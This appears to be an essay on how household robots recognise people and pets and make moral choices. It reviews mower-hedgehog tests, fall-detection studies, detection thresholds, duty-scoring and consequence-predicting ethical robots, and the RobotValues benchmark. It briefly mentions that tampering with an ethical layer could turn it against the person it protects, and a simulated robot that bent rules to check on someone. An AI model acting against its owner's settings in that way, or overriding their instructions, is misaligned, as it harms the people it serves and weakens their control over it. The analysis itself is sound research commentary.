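Some people vacuum specifically to remove spiders. Bendel would let LADYBIRD make an exception for spiders, though he admits this contradicts the idea of an animal-friendly machine. He thinks moral machines don't need a universal ethics, because in many household situations only the owner's own morality counts. Manufacturers could sell different versions, and buyers could choose between them as they do with fair-trade coffee.

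That is reasonable for spiders, at least if they don have much of a moral claim on anybody, but not for people. An owner may decide how her robot treats beetles, but not whether it ignores a visitor who has fallen. Cats are in between, because an owner has a lot of say over her pet's life but no right to have it injured for convenience.

### Hedgehogs and robotic mowers

Hedgehogs on lawns are a more serious problem than ladybirds on the living-room floor, which Bendel concedes are not a pressing one. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested 18 models of robotic mower on the carcasses of 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres, grouped into four weight classes. Each mower made 12 runs, one for each weight class in each of three body positions, for a total of 216.

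No mower detected a hedgehog before touching it, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. No mower detected the young hedgehogs (under 200 grams) at all, though some were so small that the blades passed over them. Many mowers nudged heavier hedgehogs and turned away without harming them. Others drove over them, causing injuries that ranged from small punctures to a partial decapitation.

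In some runs, the mower's front lifted as it climbed onto the hedgehog, triggering a mandatory safety device that stopped the blades. The hedgehog had at most a few spines cut, but the mower had still failed to detect an animal in front of it.

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus)*, repeated the exercise with 19 models. In a single run, one mower turned away before contact, but it drove onto the hedgehog when they repeated that run. They suspect it had sensed something larger in the background the first time, such as their camera. The risk of injury was highest for hedgehogs about 7 centimetres tall. In 2021, mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive had done significantly less damage. In the later analysis, the researchers found little evidence that any technical feature mattered,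 though newer models generally did less harm.

Rasmussen and colleagues also proposed a standard test with two sizes of dummy hedgehog and 60 runs for each. A mower would earn a "safe" label only if it never did worse than nudge a dummy or flip it over. This is strict, but it can't rule out a fairly rare fault. A mower that injures one hedgehog in 100 would still have about a 30% chance of passing all 120 runs.

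These tests matter for the hallway because the mowers failed to detect the hedgehogs, so recognition couldn't help. A robot that "halts for everything" halts only for what its sensors register. Whoever chose those sensors decided in effect that anything too small to register didn't count, possibly without thinking about hedgehogs. A kitten could also be too small for a household robot's sensors.

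Bendel's students tried to solve the problem with a prototype mower called HAPPY HEDGEHOG. It pauses whenever its thermal camera detects something warm, then examines the object with image-recognition software trained on more than 300 hedgehog pictures. Robophilosophy's *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* (2026) adds that a lamp helps at night, when commercial mowers kill young hedgehogs. The prototype recognised hedgehogs easily in the laboratory, but Bendel expects trouble from tall grass, dirty lenses and hedgehogs facing the wrong way.

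The order of the mower's two checks would also suit a robot in a hallway. The mower pauses when it detects warmth, which is a crude signal, and uses recognition only to decide what to do next. A heap of washing straight from the dryer would also stop such a robot, but only until the robot identified it.

### People on the floor

In at least one documented case, a household robot treated part of a person as dirt. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) reports that a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, lay down for a nap on the floor while her robot vacuum was running. It sucked in the ends of her hair and kept going. She couldn't turn it off, so she phoned the emergency services, and four firefighters freed her. She lost some hair but was otherwise unharmed. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, says the machine ran for more than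 a minute after catching her hair. He identified it as a Roomba, but the Roomba's maker, iRobot, said it was not one of its models.

The accident shows how a designer's assumptions can affect what a robot does, though we can't infer from one case how common such accidents are. A vacuum cleaner treats small, loose things on the floor as dirt, which works in homes where people sit on chairs and sleep in beds. But many middle-aged and older Koreans prefer to rest on the floor, according to CBS News. Recognising a person might have prevented the accident, but so might a simpler device that stopped the suction when the brush jammed. The woman in the hallway would need such a device more, since she might be unable to phone anyone.

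People on the floor are harder for a small robot to recognise than people in general, partly because its camera is so low. The camera on Ahamad and colleagues' robot is 15 centimetres above the floor. The robot uses YOLOv8-Pose, software that finds people in a picture and marks their joints. This software was trained mostly on photographs taken at human height, and it does worse from below. Ahamad and colleagues therefore convert each picture into an approximation of the view from a height of 1.5 metres. This improved fall detection by 6% with the smallest version of the software and by 12% with a larger one.

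The conversion is exact only for points on one flat plane, and a body isn't flat. The robot therefore tries planes at several distances and keeps the result with the highest confidence score. That should help it find people, but keeping the highest of several scores could also produce more false alarms.

The same family of software also misses many people when the camera looks down from above. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) reports that it found only 43% of the pedestrians in one elevated street view and 26% in another. In a quick check of six frames from almost directly overhead, it found 9%. These percentages don't carry over to a hallway, because the streets were full of small figures. They do suggest that a low error rate on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of how well the software will work with a camera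 in an unusual place.

A person's posture can also make them hard to recognise. *OmniFall* (2025) tested software on video of real accidents. General-purpose multimodal models, used without extra training, detected the moment of a fall about as well as models trained for the purpose, but they systematically missed people who were already lying on the floor. This matters for a hallway robot, which will usually arrive after the fall. Most training videos show actors who get up at once, so they contain few examples of people staying down. Models trained on artificial video in which people remain on the floor did best. Newer general-purpose models may have improved.

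*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (October 2026) shows how difficult it still is to test multimodal models for detecting falls. The study gave low-resolution thermal video to models from Google's Gemini Flash series. Six performers staged falls in a laboratory, and members of the research team staged them in one home. The laboratory performers got up within seconds, so the model classified several falls as deliberate. In the home, the camera's view included the floor on only one of eight days, so only nine falls were visible. Even detecting all nine would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system that detects three in four falls has about a 7.5% chance of doing so. The study also notes that the provider can change the model without notice and that the same request can get different answers. Either would make it hard to certify such a model as part of a safety layer.

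Radar is an alternative that needs no camera. In tests with seven people lying on a floor, *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) found that detection was close to perfect in many positions. In one difficult position, a new method detected one of the people in 57% of radar frames, up from 35%. A stationary robot could improve on this by combining frames collected over several minutes, but only if the misses are partly random. If a radiator blocks the signal, for example, collecting more frames will not help.

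There is less evidence on pets. YOLOv8-Pose was trained on photographs from MS-COCO, a collection that also labels cats and dogs, so widely available software can recognise both. The low camera presumably causes the same problems with pets, and even people have trouble seeing a black cat asleep on dark washing.

### What a small error rate means over a year

Suppose a robot in a busy household meets 20 obstacles a day, and 1% of them are people, which makes 73 encounters with people a year. If its recogniser misses the person in 2% of these encounters, the robot will mistake a person for an object about 1.5 times a year. These numbers are invented, but a 2% miss rate would be respectable.

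If the robot stops for everything, mistaking the woman for an object causes no collision, and at worst the robot asks her to move. If it pushes objects aside, it pushes a person about three times every two years. The recogniser is equally accurate in both homes, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is safe enough.

The recogniser will also mistake some objects and pets for people. If it does this with 1% of the other 7,227 obstacles in the year, it will raise 72 false alarms. Most recognisers produce a score, such as an estimated probability that the obstacle is a person, and the designer chooses the score above which the robot treats the obstacle as a person. Lowering that threshold reduces the number of missed people but increases the number of false alarms. The second row of the table shows a more cautious setting, again with invented rates.

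| Setting | People taken for something else, per year | Other obstacles taken for people, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 2% of people, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 1.5 | 72 |
| Misses 0.1% of people, wrongly flags 20% of the rest | 0.07, or one in 14 years | 1,445 |

The cautious setting is better for deciding whether to push. It makes the robot halt needlessly about four times a day, but that is much less serious than pushing somebody. The same setting would be useless for deciding whether to phone the daughter, because she would get about four false alarms a day. The robot therefore needs a different threshold for each action.

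The designer can work out each threshold by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. If pushing a person is 10,000 times as bad as halting needlessly, the robot should push only when the probability that the obstacle is a person is below about 1 in 10,000. If failing to phone for a fallen person is 100 times as bad as a needless call, the robot should phone when the probability of a fallen person is above about 1 in 100, unless the person answers first. A designer who lets the robot act on whichever label is more likely sets both thresholds at one half and so, probably without intending to, treats injuring a person as no worse than waiting for a laundry bag.

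An average miss rate can also hide failures to recognise people who have fallen, the cases that matter most. Nearly all the 73 people are standing or walking, and perhaps one has fallen. A recogniser that missed only that person would have a miss rate of 1.4%, which is better than the 2% in the example. Misses also tend to repeat. If the software can't make out the woman's dark dressing gown against the carpet, it may miss her every evening she wears it. A manufacturer should therefore separately test and report the miss rate for people on the floor.

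A threshold of 1 in 10,000 is also very hard to verify, and it would be much easier to build a robot that doesn't push things. To be 95% confident that fewer than one push in 10,000 touches a person, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 pushes without touching anyone. A robot that met 20 obstacles a day and pushed every one would take more than four years to reach that number.

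## How well machines have made such judgements

A robot that always recognised the woman in the hallway would still have to choose what to do when she refused her tablets or told it to leave her alone. Researchers have been designing machines to make such choices since at least 2005, and have built and tested some of them. The earlier projects either scored moral duties or predicted what would happen next, and the experiments used a few small robots in a laboratory. In a much larger test from 2026, which uses no robot, a model sees a picture of a home and picks an action from a list.

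### A medicine reminder that scores duties

Susan and Michael Anderson based their medicine reminder on prima facie duties, duties that hold unless a more important one overrides them. People should keep their promises, for example, but may break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. Philosophers who defend this approach have not supplied a rule for deciding which duty takes priority, but they think the answer is obvious in particular cases. The Andersons wanted a computer to work out the rule from those cases.

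In the method Anderson and Anderson describe in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, each possible action gets a score for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose a patient refuses a medicine and will come to some harm without it. The robot can tell an overseer, such as her doctor, or say nothing.

| Action | Preventing harm | Respecting her autonomy |
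|---|---|---|
| Tell the overseer | +1 | −1 |
| Say nothing | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | −2 |

The right answer in this case is to tell the overseer, so the computer learns that a gain of two points in preventing harm can justify a loss of two points in autonomy. After enough cases on which ethicists agree, a learning program produces a principle that gives the right answer in all of them. The program keeps the principle as general as it can, so that it also covers new cases.

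The principle for medicine reminders includes a third duty, to benefit the patient. It prefers telling the overseer to saying nothing if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Telling scores at least 1 point better on preventing harm.
- Telling scores at least 3 points better on benefit.
- Telling is at most 1 point worse on preventing harm, at most 3 points worse on benefit, and at most 1 point worse on autonomy.

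The refused dose meets the first condition, so the robot tells the overseer. Suppose the woman instead refuses a vitamin tablet, and telling the overseer makes no difference to harm but scores 2 points better on benefit and 2 points worse on autonomy. Then none of the conditions holds, and the robot does not tell the overseer.

This method has the advantage that anyone can read the principle and look for mistakes. The first condition ignores autonomy, so if telling the overseer scores even one point better on preventing harm, the robot will report a woman who has thought carefully about her refusal. That may be acceptable if the overseer is her doctor, who can't force her to take the tablet, but it is harder to defend if the overseer is her daughter. The third condition looks like a mistake because, read literally, it makes the robot tell the overseer even when telling is somewhat worse on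 all three counts. This may never happen in practice, since telling a doctor about a missed dose is unlikely to make it more harmful, but a principle that fits every case it was learned from can still give the wrong answer in other cases.

Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how the Andersons programmed a principle of this kind into Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. It could find the patient, bring her the medicine, talk to her and email the overseer.

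The overseer first enters when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to develop. He also enters the most good the medicine could do and how long that benefit would take to disappear. The robot recalculates its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient when its principle favours reminding, and emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

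A doctor would presumably enter a serious harm and a short time for levodopa, so the robot would send its email fairly soon after a refusal. The robot would accept a refusal of a cholesterol tablet.

The doctor has therefore done much of the judging before the robot moves. A timer set separately for each medicine could do nearly the same thing. The robot also treats its patient as a competent adult, so it couldn't deal properly with a woman whose infection had left her confused for a week.

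Anderson and Anderson developed and ran what they call an Ethical Turing Test to check their principles. An ethicist and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. The test measures whether the machine agrees with ethicists about dilemmas that somebody has already described, but not whether a robot would describe the situation correctly itself, for instance by noticing that the woman had slipped the tablet into her pocket.

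The Andersons sensibly want to keep people in charge where the ethics is disputed, but this could rule out some of the refusals for which a robot would most need judgement.

### From the reminder to EthEl

Anderson and Anderson's ethical eldercare robot, EthEl, is meant to do much more than give reminders. They describe an imagined day at an assisted living facility. EthEl reminds a resident to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and accepts it when he puts this off because he is busy talking. When he later ignores a second reminder, EthEl fetches a nurse, because his doctor has warned that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. The story explains the design well, but it isn't a test result.

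*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives a more detailed version. The robot perceives ten things, such as a low battery, the time for a reminder, a refused medicine or a person who has not moved for a long time, and uses them to score six possible actions against seven duties. The table shows the paper's example, leaving out three duties on which every action scores zero.

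| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge its battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In this case the principle selects the reminder, which keeps the robot's commitment. It must do something other than add up the scores, because charging, reminding and looking for a task each total −1.

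This version is also closer to the hallway case, since one of its duties is to prevent immobility and one of the ten perceptions is an ignored warning. The robot could presumably warn a woman who hadn't moved for a long time and notify someone if she didn't respond, but the worked example covers only a reminder. Whoever programs the sensors would still have to decide how long a person can lie still before it counts as immobility, and a woman asleep in her chair may not move much either.

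Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running the method on a simulated and a real eldercare robot. They argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That seems right for a robot that sees someone collapse, but it is less obvious for one that has to decide whether to tell the family that someone has refused a tablet.

### Utilibot, a proposal from 2005

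A robot can predict the results of each action and choose the one with the best expected result, instead of scoring duties. Cloos (2005) proposed a home robot that would do this in *The Utilibot Project*, but did not build it. The design was based on the utilitarian idea that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing.

Nobody can know all the consequences of an action in advance. Cloos answered that utilitarianism only defines what makes an action right, and that the robot can use another method to decide. The robot would estimate how likely each outcome was, multiply that by how good or bad the outcome would be, add up the results for each action, and choose the one with the highest total.

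The first Utilibot would only mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen worktop. Each chore can hurt someone if it goes wrong. A wet floor can cause a fall, so the robot would learn when its user normally walked through the kitchen and mop at other times. If unsure, it could ask whether she planned to go in within the next twenty minutes. After making tea, it would check that the stove was off.

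Cloos also wanted the robot to act when it could save a life. Its user would wear a monitor that sent her heart rhythm, blood pressure and other vital signs to the robot. If these suggested an emergency, the robot would call an ambulance, give her an aspirin to chew, put an oxygen mask on her and send her readings to the hospital.

If the woman in the hallway were wearing such a monitor, it could reveal that something was wrong even if the robot's camera mistook her for washing. Giving aspirin calls for caution, though. Cloos called these actions non-threatening and recommended aspirin for strokes, but some strokes are caused by bleeding, which aspirin can make worse. Doctors normally want a brain scan before they give it. Even a robot that followed this plan carefully could harm the person it was trying to save. Calling the ambulance carries hardly any such risk.

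### The robot and the hole

Alan Winfield's laboratory built robots that predicted consequences. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), the original account of the hole experiment, starts with a robot and a person near a hole. The robot can make four moves and scores the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's next move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
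|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Standing still is as safe for the robot as any other move, but it is one of the worst choices once the person's safety also counts, because she falls into the hole. The robot's rule is to choose whatever is least dangerous for her, and to look after itself only if its choice makes no difference to her. Here it moves ahead and right, risking a slow collision with her.

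This is the opposite of a protective stop, since the robot deliberately moves into a person's path. That could be right if the robot knows about the hole and she doesn't, but it would be dangerous if the robot were wrong about the hole.

The researchers tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks, using other e-pucks in place of people. The hole was a square 60 centimetres across that existed only in the computer's map of the arena. An overhead tracking system supplied every robot's position. Twice a second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves.

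When alone, the robot always avoided the hole. When one other e-puck headed for the hole, the robot intercepted it in every run. The other e-puck turned away because its program made it avoid obstacles.

The robot did much worse when two e-pucks needed help at once. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports that the robot rescued at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. That means it saved both about three times, only one about 16 times, and neither about 14 times.

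The robot dithered because both e-pucks started equally far from the hole and it reconsidered its choice every half second. Its successes were partly luck, because small differences between runs in where or when the e-pucks started sometimes let it detect one in danger slightly earlier and go to help it.

A rule making the rescuing robot stick with its first choice for a few seconds would probably have saved one e-puck in most of those 14 runs. The robot could make that choice at random, because neither e-puck had a better claim to be rescued. A household robot could waver in the same way between staying with a woman who has fallen and taking glucose to her husband, and a quick, arbitrary choice might be better than none there too.

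In *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) called the machine "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical. He thought even a minimally ethical robot could be useful.

### A humanoid version

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, applied the same idea to two Nao humanoids, one of which played the person. They added a separate ethical layer that checks the robot's plans before the robot carries them out. They argue that engineers can examine such a layer separately from the rest of the software, and that it can record its reasons in case something goes wrong.

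The arena had two destinations, one of them dangerous. About once a second, the layer estimated where the "person" was going from the direction of its gaze and projected a straight path there. It then evaluated up to five places to send the robot: the two destinations and three points on the person's path. For each place, it predicted where the robot and the person would end up and how close they would be to the danger.

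The layer gave priority to Asimov's laws in their usual order, which puts human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. Each law got its test:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Nobody is in danger, and the robot is heading for the dangerous place | Went to the safe place |
| The person orders it to the dangerous place | Obeyed |
| The person is walking towards danger | Stepped in to stop the person |
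| The person is walking towards danger but has ordered the robot elsewhere | Stopped the person, then carried out the order |

Vanderelst and Winfield plotted five trials of each, and the robot behaved as they had intended. Five trials are enough to show that the design works but not how often it would fail.

The experiments were also much easier than working in a home. The researchers had told the robot which place was dangerous, so it didn't have to recognise the danger itself. The stand-in for a person moved at no more than about 3 centimetres per second, while the robot could move at about 8. A brisk walker is more than 50 times as fast as the stand-in. The stand-in also stopped whenever the robot came within half a metre, whereas a real person might step round the robot or trip over it.

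Any such layer also needs good protection against tampering. It chooses the action with the highest safety score, so an intruder who made it choose the lowest could use the same predictions to harm the person.

Vanderelst and Winfield think their design could handle a refused dose. The robot would keep reminding the patient as long as the predicted harm, or the benefit she would lose, was above a threshold. A health worker or a database would supply the predictions. They did not build this version, and it would depend on much the same medical judgements as the Andersons' reminder.

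### Learning from other people's opinions

A designer who doesn't want to rely on a few ethicists could let the robot learn from a larger group. Scientific American reports that in 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University proposed "democracy-dependent algorithms", which would search the web for what people had considered acceptable and use statistics to answer new questions. Anderson and Anderson add that the two were interested in making household robots safe. In 2006, Marcello Guarini suggested training a neural network on existing moral cases so that it could judge similar ones.

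Both ideas resemble today's large language models, which also learn from enormous amounts of human writing. They share a weakness, because people write a lot about dramatic dilemmas and very little about whether to tell a woman's daughter that her mother has refused a tablet. Even if most people agreed about the tablet, the mother might have good reasons to want something else.

### RobotValues

Some engineers now use vision-language models to plan what a household robot should do next. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, tested how such models choose when people's values conflict. Their benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 scenes and 59,612 possible actions, about seven per scene.

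In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can clean the floor so that nobody slips, or try to comfort her. In another, the robot is clearing a storage area when the owner stops to look through a box of mementos. This resembles the case of the woman sorting photographs on the hallway floor, because the robot has to decide whether to keep working around the person.

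Language models wrote all the scenes, and none comes from a real home. The models started from profiles of people in 64 countries who had answered the World Values Survey. For each scene, a model suggested 17 actions, each meant to serve a different value, such as privacy, dignity or efficiency. It then made up the reactions of the people affected, which determined the value each action counted as serving. Another model drew the picture for each scene.

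Han and colleagues started with 16,000 scenes and kept 54% of them. A language model did most of the filtering. One of the researchers then checked the remaining 10,073 pictures in about 30 hours, or roughly 11 seconds each. That is long enough to spot an extra hand, but probably too short to judge whether a family in that country would find the scene believable.

#### What the models preferred

Han and colleagues tested ten models used in robotics. They first asked each model to choose the most appropriate action five times per scene, listing the actions in a different order each time.

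They used these choices to score each value with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from the results of individual contests. Each choice counts as a win for the value the tested model picked over the values it passed up. If safety has a score of 3 and privacy a score of 1, safety should win 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, of the contests between them.

Safety was among the strongest areas for most models, as was accommodation, which means fitting in with what people are doing. The models did badly on privacy and on protecting sensitive information.

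Han and colleagues consider this worrying because other studies have found that privacy matters to potential users of household robots. But these priorities aren't wrong in themselves, and the benchmark deliberately has no correct answers here. A woman who is afraid of lying helpless on the floor might want a robot with these priorities, while someone who hates being watched would want to change them.

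#### What happened when they were told to choose differently

Han and colleagues therefore told the models which value to prioritise and counted how often the models picked an action that served it. The table separates cases where the instruction matched the model's usual choice from cases where the two conflicted.

| Model | Instruction matches usual choice | Instruction conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
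| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 78.7% | 17.6% |
| Molmo2-8B | 76.3% | 19.6% |
| Molmo2-ER | 70.9% | 20.4% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 69.1% | 19.7% |
| InternVL3-2B | 65.3% | 16.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3% | 20.7% |
| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9% | 21.9% |
| Choosing at random | about 35% | about 20% |

When the instruction conflicted with a model's usual choice, six of the ten models did worse than chance. They still followed it some of the time, since a model that always repeated its usual choice would have scored zero. But if a woman told one of these six to put her privacy first, it would follow her instruction only about one time in five when it would usually have chosen otherwise.

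One possible explanation is that the models didn't understand which action served which value. Han and colleagues checked this by asking the models to name the value behind each action. Models did better when they had named it correctly, but still scored only 16% to 29% in conflicting cases, so misunderstanding explains only part of the problem.

Specific instructions worked somewhat better. When Han and colleagues replaced broad values such as "privacy" with detailed ones, such as protecting an item labelled for someone's allergy, every model improved in the conflicting cases, but the best reached only 31%. An owner would therefore do better to tell the robot "don't come into the bathroom" than "respect my privacy", though she couldn't rely on either instruction.

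Extra training helped much more. Han and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model on 70% of the scenes and tested it on scenes it had not seen. Its score on conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. Part of this improvement may be specific to the benchmark, because the same pipeline produced both sets of scenes. On a separate test, in which models choose between written answers that reflect different values, training raised the model's score only from 48% to 53.5%.

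A designer might instead put the owner's ranking of values in an ordinary program, much as Misselhorn proposed for her care robot, so that the model would not need to follow such instructions. The model would only label which value each action served, and the program would choose the action. The labels would sometimes be wrong, but the program would apply the owner's ranking every time.

#### What the benchmark leaves out

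The models were small by current standards. Those with a size in their names have between two and eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small models suit robots because they can run without an internet connection. Han and colleagues left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They wanted to include Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, but found it too expensive and its usage limits too strict. Larger models may follow such instructions much better, so these scores don't establish a limit on what robots can do.

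The fall in the hallway would be a poor fit for RobotValues, because Han and colleagues wanted only scenes in which no action was clearly better than the others, and calling for help is clearly the best action here. They also removed actions that ignored major safety problems, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still choose a dangerous action if offered one. Han and colleagues mention separate tests by Sermanet and colleagues (2025) that address this by checking whether models recognise unsafe robot actions.

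The results also don't show whether the models prefer acting to waiting. Han and colleagues sorted actions by the value each one served, and accommodating someone could mean either standing still or moving out of the way. For a robot that has stopped in a hallway, the choice between moving and waiting matters at least as much as the ranking of privacy and safety.

### Months in a real home

Of these machines, only the Andersons' eldercare robots and the e-pucks and Naos in Winfield's laboratory were physical, and in Winfield's experiments other robots stood in for people. RobotValues used computer-generated pictures, and the robot that bent rules to check on someone in the bathroom existed only in simulation. None of these projects reports how well a robot made judgements over months in somebody's home. Luperto and colleagues left robots in homes for at least ten weeks, but they measured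 whether the robots could find people and finish their jobs, not whether they chose well when values conflicted.

Such a trial would need many homes, because hard cases are rare. To be 95% confident that a robot gets at least 95% of them right, researchers would have to watch it handle 59 in a row without a mistake. If a hard case comes up once a month in each home, that takes almost five years in one home, or about three months in 20 homes. Falls are rarer. If each resident fell twice a year, researchers would need to watch 30 homes for about a year to see 59 falls.

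Researchers would also need a way to decide what counts as a mistake. That is easy for a fall, since the robot either got help or didn't. If the woman refused a tablet, they could ask her the next day whether the robot had done what she wanted, and ask her doctor separately. It would be useful to know how often, if ever, the two disagree.

Some problems would appear only after a while. The woman might learn to answer "I'm fine" without thinking because it makes the robot go away. The manufacturer might replace the model halfway through the year, and the results from the first six months would be for a robot no longer in use.
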